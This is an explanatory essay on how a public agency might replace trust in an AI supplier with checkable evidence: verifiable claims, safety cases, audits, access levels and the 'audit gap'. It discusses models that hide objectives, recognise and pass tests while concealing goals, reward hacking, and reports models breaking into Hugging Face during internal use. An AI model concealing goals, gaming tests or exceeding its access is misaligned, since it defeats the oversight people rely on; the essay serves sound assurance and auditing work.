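# Replacing trust in AI with evidence that can be checked

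## Trust, reliance and evidence

Most people who use an AI system cannot tell how its developer trained it, what hidden instructions it runs under, or how it will handle a case nobody has tried yet. So they rely on the developer's claim that the system is safe, on its good behavior so far, or on how knowledgeable its writing sounds. Researchers, auditors and engineers have proposed several ways to replace these with evidence that can be checked. A developer can state its claims precisely enough for others to test them, and can let outsiders examine the system. Cryptographic methods can show which model produced an answer. Researchers can look for evidence in a model's internal workings, and some answers can come with a proof that they are correct. Where these methods are not enough, the user can limit what the system is able to do.

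Each of these proposals has drawbacks, and each requires the user to trust something else instead, such as an auditor or a computer chip. In a hypothetical case, a supplier offers a public benefits agency an AI system that reads applications for housing and disability payments, drafts the decisions and files them. Filing is the most serious step because a claimant who is wrongly refused gets no money until somebody notices the mistake. The supplier says the system is safe. The agency's managers, who liked a demonstration of it, must decide whether to rely on it.

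### Trusting people and relying on things

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argues that trusting someone, unlike merely relying on them, means depending on their good will towards you. You can rely on people's habits, fear or wish for profit without trusting them. Baier imagines customers who keep buying food at the local shop after someone has poisoned goods on its shelves, because they have nowhere else to go. They may rely on the new security guards to scare off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him careful. If they also believe that he does not want them harmed, they trust him too. In practice the two attitudes are often mixed.

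Trust differs from reliance in that it can be betrayed. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. Baier remarks that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, much less betrayed them.

Baier distinguished two attitudes towards people, but the distinction is also useful for machines. *Interpersonal trust* here means relying on someone because one believes in their goodwill or character, so that failure feels like betrayal. *Reliance* on its own means acting on the expectation that something will work, with no belief about its goodwill, as people do when they take a lift. Someone might claim that an AI system has, or could have, something like goodwill, but the agency would want evidence for that claim, as for any other about the system.

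Baier also argues that when we trust someone with a thing we care about, we give them some discretion over how to look after it, as we do with surgeons and plumbers. This discretion makes them useful, but it also lets them hide incompetence or ill will by passing off a bad result as an honest judgement call. On this account, the special danger of trust is harm that we have not yet noticed.

An AI system that decides benefit claims has discretion, whether or not we think it has good will. The rules may require adequate proof of income, and the system has to decide whether a blurred photograph of a payslip is enough. A claimant who receives a polite refusal letter cannot tell whether the system weighed the payslip or misread it, and a manager who later reads the letter cannot tell either without checking the file.

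Baier's discussion of the words "Trust me!" applies to the supplier's assurance to the managers. Most adults cannot decide to trust someone just because they are asked to. If we already trust the speaker, the words at best reassure us. Otherwise, the proper reply is to ask what reason we have to trust the speaker.

### Why a good impression is weak evidence

In *AI and Trust* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust, which concerns a friend's intentions, from what he calls social trust, the confidence that strangers and organisations will behave predictably. A friend who carries a parcel across town for you acts from morals and concern for reputation. The post office delivers it mainly because laws and technology make it reliable, and only that kind of arrangement can grow into a worldwide delivery service. Schneier's social trust is close to what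 Baier calls reliance.

People use one word for both, and so, he argues, they mistake services for friends. They already do this with companies, and he expects them to do it more with AI because we are primed to treat whatever speaks our language as a person. We also tend to assume that a thing is the same inside as it is on the surface. That works well enough with people, but a conversational AI system seems like a person on the surface and is entirely unlike one inside. Companies also chose to give these systems a human manner when they could have built something more like a search engine, and they profit from the mistake. When a chatbot recommends a hotel, the customer cannot tell from its friendly tone whether the hotel is the best deal or whether its owner paid for the mention.

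A blog post on self-driving cars, *Social vs. Interpersonal Trust and AV Safety* (2023), applies the argument to carmakers. It accuses them of encouraging the public to trust their software as if it were a superhuman driver, although a computer driver has no moral code and does not fear jail.

Schneier reports no experiment, and a good deal of his essay is prediction about what companies will do. But the core of the case survives without any view about corporate motives. It can be put in terms of evidence. An observation supports the belief that a system is sound only to the extent that a sound system is more likely than an unsound one to produce it:

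odds after = odds before × (chance of the observation if sound ÷ chance if unsound)

Say the managers start at even odds. They read a draft letter that is fluent, polite and confident. If a sound system writes such letters 95% of the time and an unsound system also writes them 95% of the time, the ratio is 1, and they should still be at even odds after reading a hundred of them. Now let them run the system on old cases whose correct outcomes they know, with a pass mark that a sound system reaches 95% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds by 4.75, which takes the managers from 50% to about 83%. (The numbers are made up. The arithmetic is not.)

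The ratio for manner is likely to be near 1 for both people and AI systems, though for different reasons. According to the philosopher Onora O'Neill in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, because they get nowhere if others easily see through them. An AI system can give a misleading impression without anyone intending to deceive. If the developer trains it to give replies that people like, it will acquire a pleasant and assured manner whether or not its decisions are right. Managers therefore learn little from a good impression, but they can still learn something from a bad one, since a system that writes gibberish is probably not deciding claims well either.

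### Placing trust well

O'Neill's own concern was with public life. In the BBC's Reith Lectures, published in part as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), she challenged the common view that Britain suffered from a crisis of trust and needed more accountability and openness to cure it. She thought this remedy had failed. In a later lecture on audit, she argued that the aim is to trust the trustworthy and refuse trust to the rest, rather than to increase trust, and that this requires evidence about who is trustworthy.

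Opinion polls do not provide evidence that a particular person or system is trustworthy. O'Neill cites a 2007 survey in which 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists. Such figures record attitudes to a type of person, so they do not help a patient judge her own doctor. Popularity is also a poor guide, since many clients trusted Bernard Madoff, who defrauded them. If a supplier tells an agency that forty other agencies have bought its AI system, the managers learn only that those agencies trusted it.

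They need evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motivation, usually on a narrow question such as whether this claim is true or whether this party will keep this promise. In the Reith Lectures, O'Neill says we get such evidence by active inquiry, tracing a claim to its source and running some checks. She is wary of transparency for the same reason, since publishing more can bury people in material they have no means to assess. A supplier could give the agency a thousand pages of technical documentation and leave it no better able to judge the supplier's claims.

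Two of her warnings apply to nearly every kind of check on AI. One is that evidence only specialists can use does not help non-specialists place trust, even if it makes the specialists behave better. The other is that measurement changes what people do. Schools judged by exam results have reason to pick easier exams, and hospitals judged by waiting lists have reason to favour the procedures that shorten them fastest. A supplier whose contract depends on one test score has the same temptation.

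### The people behind the system

None of this shows that the agency could or should do without trust altogether. One respectable view is that some trust in the people behind a system is both proper and unavoidable, and most of the arguments for it come from the same authors.

Part of the case is practical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* points out that our plans depend on more information than any of us can collect and verify alone. An agency that tried to check everything would decide no claims. A stronger reason is Baier's point that even a simple task can require discretion. She discusses a parent who trusts a child to post an important letter. In Washington on Inauguration Day the authorities had sealed the mailboxes, so a child who found one sealed would have had to do the sensible thing and bring the letter home. The agency's contract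 can't cover every situation either, because no list of tests covers every fault. An engineer at the supplier may one day find a fault that nobody asked about, and whether the agency hears of it in time depends a good deal on whether she and her managers want to report it.

Baier and Schneier disagree about whether one can trust a company. Baier counts firms and nations among the "artificial" persons whom people can trust. Schneier thinks this is the confusion he is warning about, because corporations, in his view, are as immoral as the law and their reputations let them be. He still wants the law to make the people who control AI systems trustworthy, much as it binds doctors and lawyers to act in their clients' interests, since a human being is always responsible for what the system does.

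The disagreement is about what happens when good will costs money. Even Baier's decent shopkeeper wants his customers unharmed "at least as long as" that does not interfere with his profits. It seems sensible for the agency to credit the supplier's staff with good will where they have shown it, for example by reporting their own errors, and to rely on it least where honesty would lose the supplier the contract.

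### Taking someone's word, verifying, and zero trust

An agency can take its supplier's word that an AI system works. This takes little effort and is enough for a system that suggests headlines for the staff newsletter, but it is reckless for one that can cut off a disabled person's income.

"Trust, but verify" describes a more demanding stance. Ronald Reagan made the phrase, a Russian proverb (*doveryai, no proveryai*), famous in English. The writer Suzanne Massie says she taught it to him. *Reagan's Evolving Views of Russians and their Relevance Today*, the Wilson Center's report of a lecture she gave in 2008, places the lesson just before Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik. Reagan used the proverb again when the two men signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. According to the transcript, *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range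 Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), Gorbachev replied that Reagan repeated it at every meeting.

Verifying the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, took a lot of work. Inspectors first visited every site that either country had declared, 31 in the United States and 133 in the Soviet Union, to confirm the declared figures. Each side could then make 20 short-notice inspections a year, later reduced to 15 and then 10. Each could also station up to 30 inspectors permanently outside a former missile plant on the other's territory. According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), the United States carried out 851 inspections over thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540.

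Inspection under the INF Treaty did not remove the need for trust. O'Neill says that where we have proofs we do not need to trust, but the inspectors did not have proof of everything. They could confirm what was at the declared sites, while the two governments still had to settle disputes and keep cooperating, which they did through a joint commission that met 26 times. Reagan said at the signing that he hoped the treaty would begin a working relationship. It seems to have done so among the inspectors. In The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, one American site commander spoke of his lasting respect for the Soviet officers he had worked with. Inspection also made the relationship easier to defend at home. The proverb "trust, but verify" helped to calm American conservatives who disliked the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *President Is a Proverb-ial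 Storyteller With Russians*.

The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017, since updated). Evidence shows what was true when it was gathered, so if the agency tests the system in spring and the supplier updates it in autumn, the agency has evidence about the spring version.

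*Zero trust* is an approach from computer security in which the defender checks every request, regardless of who sent it or where it came from. An agency that applied this approach to an AI system would not give the system standing permission to open files or issue decisions, however well the supplier had behaved. The name is an exaggeration, because the agency would still depend on whatever does the checking.

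### What a check rests on

When a shop sells cheese by weight, the customer cannot test the scale, and the shopkeeper gains if it shows too high a weight. So an inspector from the local authority tests the scale against reference weights and puts a seal over the part that adjusts it. The customer looks at the seal before paying. The inspector is the *verifier*, the person, organisation or program that checks a claim.

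A customer can rely on the inspector's seal on a shop scale only if several conditions hold. The inspector must have been honest and competent, and his reference weights correct. Nobody must be able to forge the seal, or to remove and replace it without leaving a mark. The mechanism must not have drifted since the inspection, and the shopkeeper must start with an empty pan. Everything that must work or be honest for a check to be reliable is called the *trusted base*. The seal moves most of the customer's trust from a shopkeeper with a motive to cheat to an inspector who hopefully has none. That is an improvement, but it would disappear if the shopkeeper paid the inspector for each seal.

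A customer who doubts the inspector can bring a one-kilogram weight from home and put it on the scale. She then no longer needs the inspector's word, but the weight she brought must be accurate. Her *residual trust* is whatever she must still take on someone's word after all her checks, including things no scale can measure, such as where the cheese came from. O'Neill thinks some residual trust always remains, because every safeguard ultimately rests on trust.

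The agency can apply both ideas to anything the supplier offers as evidence, by asking what must be true for it to count and what it leaves uncovered. Its managers will start by turning "safe" into claims that could be shown false. They will find out which outsiders have examined the system and on what terms, then ask for proof that the model now in use is the one those outsiders examined. They will ask what researchers can learn from the model's internals and which parts of a benefits decision could come with a proof. They will work out what caseworkers must check themselves and whether caseworkers have the time and knowledge to do it, and restrict what the system can do without permission. The supplier will eventually offer a more capable version, so the managers will ask whether the same checks would still work on it. Then they will write down what they are still taking on trust, and from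 whom, and decide whether to use the system.

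## Stating a claim so that it can be checked

The agency cannot test the supplier's assurance that its system is safe, because no event would force the supplier to admit that the assurance was false. If the system denies payment to a claimant who was entitled to it, the supplier can reply that every system makes a few mistakes, or that "safe" meant secure against hackers.

A *verifiable claim* is precise enough that, if it is false, someone other than its maker can gather evidence to show that. To get one from the supplier, the managers have to specify the property, the version of the system, the conditions in which the property should hold, what evidence will count, who will check it and what result would refute the claim. "On housing applications like last year's, version 4.2 wrongly refuses at most 1% of eligible people" covers the property, the version and the conditions. The managers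 might add that their own staff will run the system on 1,000 old applications, and agree with the supplier in advance how many wrong refusals would refute the claim.

Each omission lets the supplier explain away poor results. If the claim doesn't specify a version, the supplier can blame any failure on a release it has since replaced. If it doesn't specify conditions, the supplier can say the failures came from cases the system was never meant to handle. And if no one decides beforehand what result would refute the claim, the supplier can present almost any score as respectable.

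### The programme of 2020

The effort to make AI developers state such claims goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020). People from OpenAI, Google, universities and research institutes wrote the report, which grew out of a 2019 workshop in San Francisco on trust in AI generally. While writing, they narrowed the subject to claims that outsiders can check. Companies had already published many ethics principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether a company kept to them.

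The report's examples of developers' claims range from a promise to follow stated rules on data use to a promise to "act in a way that aligns with society's interests". With the right records, an outsider could catch a developer breaking its data rules, but it is hard to imagine what records would show that it had acted against society's interests.

Brundage and colleagues used "verification" to mean evidence and argument that make a claim more or less likely to be true, and did not require certainty. They proposed ten mechanisms for producing such evidence, but accepted that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

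| Group | Mechanism | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party auditing | Outsiders assess claims that developers would otherwise assess themselves |
| Institutions | Red-team exercises | Testers try to misuse or break the system before others do |
| Institutions | Bias and safety bounties | Developers reward people who find and report flaws |
| Institutions | Sharing of incidents | Developers tell others when a system behaves in unexpected ways |
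| Software | Audit trails | Developers keep records that let investigators trace a failure |
| Software | Interpretability | Researchers study how a model arrives at its outputs |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Technical protections back up a promise of privacy |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Security features in chips support claims about privacy and security |
| Hardware | High-precision compute measurement | A laboratory reports in detail how much computing power a project used |
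| Hardware | Compute support for academia | Governments pay for computing power so that academics can test industry's claims |

### What companies did with their promises

The eight voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 were a natural test of the programme. They covered subjects such as red-teaming, sharing information about risks, and securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked how far the public could confirm that the companies had kept them.

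Researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple, which had signed much later than the others, scored lowest, with 13.3%.

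A low score does not show that a company broke its promise. Most of the commitments did not oblige anyone to publish anything, so a company with excellent security and a policy of silence would score zero for security. On the security of model weights, eleven companies did score zero. (The abstract gives the average for that commitment as 17% and the results section as 22.9%. The scores reported for individual companies fit 17%.)

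High scores need the same care. Fourteen companies got the full score for marking AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they had no models that generate either. Meta's partnerships with child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues blame much of this on the wording of the commitments. Two careful readers can look at the same documents and disagree about whether a company has kept a promise to "advance privacy", and the study's two readers disagreed about a quarter of the time.

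The scores also show that companies had only partly adopted some of the ten mechanisms by the end of 2024. Red-teaming was familiar, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented exercises covering every kind of risk named in the commitments. Eight of the sixteen companies scored zero on bounties for outsiders who report flaws. All sixteen belonged to an information-sharing forum, but only seven could show that they belonged to one that shared information about risks.

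Outside testing has grown, mostly by voluntary agreement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' safety policies and found only intentions to explore oversight by third parties or boards. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute are among the organisations that now test leading models before release. The institute evaluated more than 30 leading models in 2024 and 2025, according to *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026). Some of the programme has become law. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* ties the company's risk assessments to that law and to the EU's AI Act.

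The software and hardware mechanisms are further behind. Researchers study the internals of models, but independent evaluators rarely publish evidence from inside a model. Secure hardware can protect an inspection of a small or medium-sized model, but Seth and Sankarapu report that it is still too slow to be practical for the largest ones. The White House commitments did not mention compute measurement or computing power for academics.

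### Joining claims into a safety case

To decide whether the system is safe enough to use, the agency will usually need more than one claim. A system that almost never refuses people wrongly might still send their medical records to the wrong address. The agency needs several claims and an argument that connects them, which engineers call a *safety case*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers of the most advanced models to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

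A common way to build a case for a claim, used in aviation, nuclear power and defence, is to separate claims, arguments and evidence. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, the case starts from a top claim, which rests on smaller claims. Each smaller claim has supporting evidence and an argument for why that evidence is relevant. The case lists anything asserted without support as an assumption.

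The agency's top claim might be that version 4.2 is safe enough to draft housing decisions for a caseworker to approve. One of the smaller claims is that it wrongly refuses at most 1% of eligible people, and the evidence is the test on 1,000 old applications. The argument linking the test to this claim is that next year's applications will resemble last year's, so the error rate will carry over. If the government changes the housing rules in April, that argument fails. The test result is still accurate, but it no longer supports the claim. Writing the argument down lets managers see which assumption no longer holds, which they would miss if they looked only at the score.

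In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying the idea before a model is finished. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for what it does. OpenAI calls this goal an "aspirational north star" and concedes that safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of capability bring new complexity.

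The documentation would have to cover how training discourages bad behaviour and how the developer contains and monitors the model. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member would look for weaknesses in the case and write a dissent, which the people in charge of the run would have to answer. Any senior reviewer could then veto the run. Auditors would get enough access to check the case, and the company would have a plan for pausing the affected runs if somebody discovered a fact that undermined it. OpenAI also wants developers to keep tamper-proof transcripts of what its agents do, which would be an audit trail of the kind proposed in 2020.

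The dissent and the vetoes are good practice, but the people who would exercise them work for the company that wants to finish the run, so an outsider has to rely mainly on the auditors. The proposal also covers only reinforcement learning and not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, so the agency could not use such a safety case to justify its own use of a finished model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that the full version would be far ahead of current practice and might still not be enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage.

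### What a test can settle

A safety case is only as good as its evidence, and some claims are much easier to support than others. The easiest claim to support is that a system can do something. If the supplier says that its system can read a handwritten payslip, the managers can test it on a few.

Checking a claim about an error rate takes more work, but a test can settle it if the task is well defined. For example, managers could check the claim that version 4.2 wrongly refuses at most 1% of eligible people by running it on a random sample of 1,000 old applications from eligible people. If the true rate were exactly 1%, they would expect ten wrong refusals, but chance alone would produce four or fewer about 3% of the time, and 17 or more about as often. Four or fewer is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1%, and 17 or more is good evidence that the supplier is wrong. Any number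 in between is inconclusive, and the managers would need a larger sample. This assumes that the supplier has never seen the applications, since otherwise it could have trained the system on the answers.

*Absence claims*, which state that a system lacks some property, are harder to check. An example is "The system cannot help anyone forge a payslip." One successful attempt refutes this claim, but a hundred failed attempts may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to ask. The claim that a model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal that it pursues without revealing it, is even harder to check. A model with such an objective may conceal it during testing, and its record of behaviour would then be the same as that of a model without one.

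### How much a pass is worth

Suppose the managers think there is a 5% chance that the supplier's model hides an objective, such as saving the agency money at the claimants' expense. Out of 10,000 models like it, 500 would hide an objective and 9,500 would be honest. If 99% of the honest models and 90% of the others pass a behavioural test, 9,405 honest models and 450 that hide an objective will pass. A model that passes therefore has a 450 in 9,855 chance of hiding an objective, so a pass lowers the managers' estimate only from 5% to 4.6%.

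Passing ten such tests would bring the figure down to about 2% if the tests were independent, but they probably are not. A model that passes one test because it recognises that it is being tested may well pass the other nine for the same reason.

Now take a test that catches 95% of concealing models and gives a false alarm for 1% of honest ones. It passes the same 9,405 honest models but only 25 concealing ones, which make up 0.27% of the 9,430 that pass. Passing this test would be a good reason for confidence. An alarm would also be informative, since 475 of the 570 models that set it off, or 83%, would be concealers.

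The 0.27% figure holds only if the test's catch rate is the same for models like the supplier's. Researchers have to measure that rate on models whose secrets they already know, often because they put the secrets there themselves. The supplier's model may hide things differently. If the test catches only half of the models that hide things that way, the chance that the supplier's model is hiding something after it passes is 2.6%. If the test catches only a tenth, the chance is 4.6%, almost what it was before the test.

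Usually they will not know which of these applies. If they think there is a 50% chance that the 95% catch rate carries over, and expect a catch rate of 10% if it does not, a pass leaves the risk at about 2.5%. Nearly all of that comes from their doubt about whether the 95% carries over. They would gain much more from evidence that the test works on models like the supplier's than from raising its laboratory score from 95% to 99%.

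Seth and Sankarapu cite laboratory results in this range for probes, which are programs that read a model's internal activity. In realistic test scenarios, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate. Those rates are for detecting single deceptive responses, which is a different task from establishing that a model has no hidden objective.

### The audit gap

In their position paper, Seth and Sankarapu match types of claim to types of evidence. They say governments increasingly expect assurance that behavioural tests cannot give. These tests produce *behavioural evidence*, which is drawn only from what a system outputs or does. Most outside evaluation of AI models produces only this kind of evidence.

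| Claim | Behavioural evidence | Evidence from the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or robustness stays within set bounds | Sufficient | Not needed |
| A capability is present | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

Here, "needed" means necessary but not necessarily sufficient. Seth and Sankarapu say that the study of model internals is not yet mature enough to settle such claims by itself.

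They call an assurance *fragile* if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if what the testers saw does not support what the developer claims. A fragile claim can still be true. Suppose the supplier's model passes the weak test above and the supplier then announces that the model has no hidden objective. The announcement is probably correct, since the chance of a concealer is only 4.6%, but it was already likely to be correct before the test.

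They call the wider problem the *audit gap*, the difference between the access to a model that a rule's accepted evidence requires and the access that independent verifiers can actually get. To measure it, they coded 21 instruments green, amber or red. Seventeen are laws, codes and guidelines from 13 jurisdictions. The other four were added for comparison and include a vetoed Californian bill and the companies' own safety frameworks. Green means that verifiers can routinely check what the instrument calls for. Amber means that they can check part of it, or could with better access. Red means that they would need access that nobody currently provides at scale.

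No instrument came out wholly green. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, did best with a mixture of green and amber, because it mostly sticks to claims that behavioural tests can support. Sixteen instruments were amber and three were red, among them SB 53, and a United Nations resolution received no colour. (The text speaks of four red rows, apparently because it counts the vetoed bill twice.)

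The coding depends on several judgement calls, which Seth and Sankarapu largely acknowledge. They checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal text and used secondary sources for the rest. They based verifiers' access on what four evaluation organisations routinely received under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They also had to decide what each instrument presupposes. Under SB 53, for example, developers publish a report on how they assess catastrophic risk. Seth and Sankarapu infer that such a report means little unless the developer can establish that its model lacks certain dangerous properties, and they code the law red because outsiders cannot verify that. Someone who reads SB 53 only as a disclosure law would see a much smaller gap.

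The overall result held under other codings of the five most doubtful rows. This gives only limited reassurance, because the result follows from the premise that behaviour cannot establish that something is absent, and recoding a row does not change that premise. The argument about hidden objectives is stronger than the count of 21 instruments, which mainly illustrates it.

One reply is that governments do not need certainty, because aviation regulators accept safety cases that put a limit on the probability of disaster and AI regulators could do the same. Seth and Sankarapu agree for claims about bias or a narrow capability, but they answer that engineers know fairly well how aircraft fail, within limits set by physics, and nobody knows advanced AI that well. They would reconsider if, over the next two or three years, evaluators routinely used behaviour alone to catch hidden objectives before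 release. If evidence from model internals cannot be made reproducible either, they want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims.

### Five claims in place of "it is safe"

The agency can do that narrowing itself. Its managers strike "the system is safe" out of the draft contract and write five claims instead.

| Claim | Evidence and verifier | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
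| On applications like last year's, version 4.2 wrongly refuses at most 1% of eligible people | Agency staff run it on 1,000 old applications from eligible people, which the supplier has never seen | 17 or more wrong refusals |
| Every decision the agency receives comes from version 4.2, the version its staff tested | The agency's security team checks a signed record that comes with each decision | A valid record that names another version |
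| Given the facts on file, every payment that version 4.2 calculates follows the published rules | A separate program, which the agency controls, recalculates each payment | One payment that breaks the rules |
| Version 4.2 cannot file a decision that no caseworker has approved | Outside testers try to make it do so in a copy of the agency's system | One unapproved filing |
| Version 4.2 has no hidden objective, such as saving the agency money | Outside researchers test its behaviour and examine its internals | Proof that it pursues such an objective |

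The claim about filing is also an absence claim, but it is easier to check because whether the system can file a decision by itself depends on permissions in ordinary software, which an engineer can read and change. Nobody can yet read a model's objectives in that way, so a clean result on the last claim would tell the managers only that the figure is between 0.27% and 4.6%.

The managers can ask the supplier for a narrower claim that a test can settle. Agency staff could take 500 old applications and run each one twice, once as it stands and once with a note in the file saying that the housing budget is overspent. The supplier would claim that the note does not change the number of refusals. If refusals rise, the managers have caught the kind of behaviour they feared. If refusals do not rise, the managers know that this note did not change these decisions in a test, but they still have little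 more than the supplier's word that there are no other hidden objectives.

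## Letting outsiders check what a developer says

The agency's staff can count wrongful refusals themselves, but they need outside help to look for a hidden objective. The supplier controls access to much of the evidence, which is in the model's weights, its training records and the memories of the people who trained it. The supplier will not publish this material, partly for good reasons. Training records contain trade secrets, and a full description of the supplier's security would help a thief. Most of the agency's managers could not interpret the material even if it were published.

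Publicly traded companies have a similar problem with their accounts, so they show their books to an outside accountant, who publishes an opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something like this for the developers of the most capable AI models. Outsiders with deep access to non-public information would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with accepted standards. The agency would then rely on the auditor instead of the developer. How much that helps depends on the terms under which the auditor works.

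### From contract to report

Those terms are usually in a private contract. One exception is *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026), in which Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, set out what it had agreed to.

The parties first agree on which claims the auditor will check, and about which models. Transluce, for example, will examine the effectiveness of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring). Brundage and colleagues want auditors together to cover a wider range of risks, including deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to look at the whole company, because a model can do damage inside it even if the model is never released to the public.

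Then the parties agree on access. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will work in OpenAI's offices on a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the notes a model writes for itself before it answers. They can also read transcripts from earlier training and tests, and run some tests of their own. They have to ask to see anything more, and OpenAI decides. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends. OpenAI pays for the computing power, and Transluce takes no fee.

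Auditors also need to interview staff, because documents rarely show them what to look for. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says of employees, "They tell you what you're missing." For example, an engineer may mention that a monitor broke down in March, which nobody would have guessed from the monitoring reports.

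At the end of an audit, the company reads the draft report. Under Transluce's contract, OpenAI can ask Transluce to black out intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will not learn from Transluce if the worst behaviour turns up in one of those. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version and can hear disputes. Transluce may also publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The managers should read that part of any audit report first.

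### How much the auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. The right-hand column below applies them to the agency's system.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor might find |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black-box") | Send inputs and read the answers | The system refuses more people when a note in the file mentions an overspent budget |
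| Partial internals ("grey-box") | Also see some inner values, such as the probability of each possible next word | The system came close to approving a claim that it refused |
| Full weights ("white-box") | Run, inspect and retrain a copy of the model | A little retraining brings back a behaviour that the supplier had trained away |
| Documents and records ("outside-the-box") | Read code, training data and internal test results | The supplier rewarded the system during training for keeping payments low |

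An auditor who sees only a model's outputs has to search for failures by trial and error, and can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. An auditor with the model's weights can search much faster by calculating which changes to an input make a bad answer more likely. Casper and colleagues add that tests from outside can mislead because a model may do well on questions that were in its training data. The auditor would discover this only from the training records. An auditor who finds a failure from outside also often cannot tell what caused it, or whether the developer's repair removed the cause or just hid the failure.

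Each additional person with access to a model's weights increases the risk of theft. Casper and colleagues respond that auditors don't need their own copy. Auditors can run their analyses on the developer's servers or work in a secure room, under contracts that penalize leaks. This seems to address the risk of theft. Full access would narrow the audit gap that Seth and Sankarapu measured, but it wouldn't settle every claim, because nobody can yet read a model's objectives from its weights.

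The timing of an auditor's access also matters. Outside testers have often received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A model can do serious harm while the developer is using it internally, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Many risks depend on how a company monitors its models, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. And a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the embedded work it recommends, but the first two reasons hold regardless of who gives them.

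### Four levels of assurance

Two companies can both announce that an independent auditor has examined them, even if one auditor spent a weekend testing a chatbot and the other spent three months studying the training records. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits.

| Level | What the auditors do | What confidence it gives | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
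| AAL-1 | Match the best practice of early 2026, relying heavily on what the company tells them | Mainly about the properties of a particular system | A baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company more broadly | Some confidence about risks from the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
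| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted, across the company's systems, processes and risks | More than AAL-2, though serious deception remains possible | Nobody yet, except in pilots |
| AAL-4 | Check so thoroughly that a lie by the company would come to light | Enough to rule out any deception that matters | Nobody yet, except in later pilots |

"Frontier" here covers systems no more than a year behind the best. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Anyone auditing a leading developer therefore has to assume, for now, that the company is not seriously trying to deceive them, and that assumption is part of the agency's trusted base.

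### METR's report on four companies

The first large trial of company-wide auditing ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the nonprofit METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report that no company had the right to veto.

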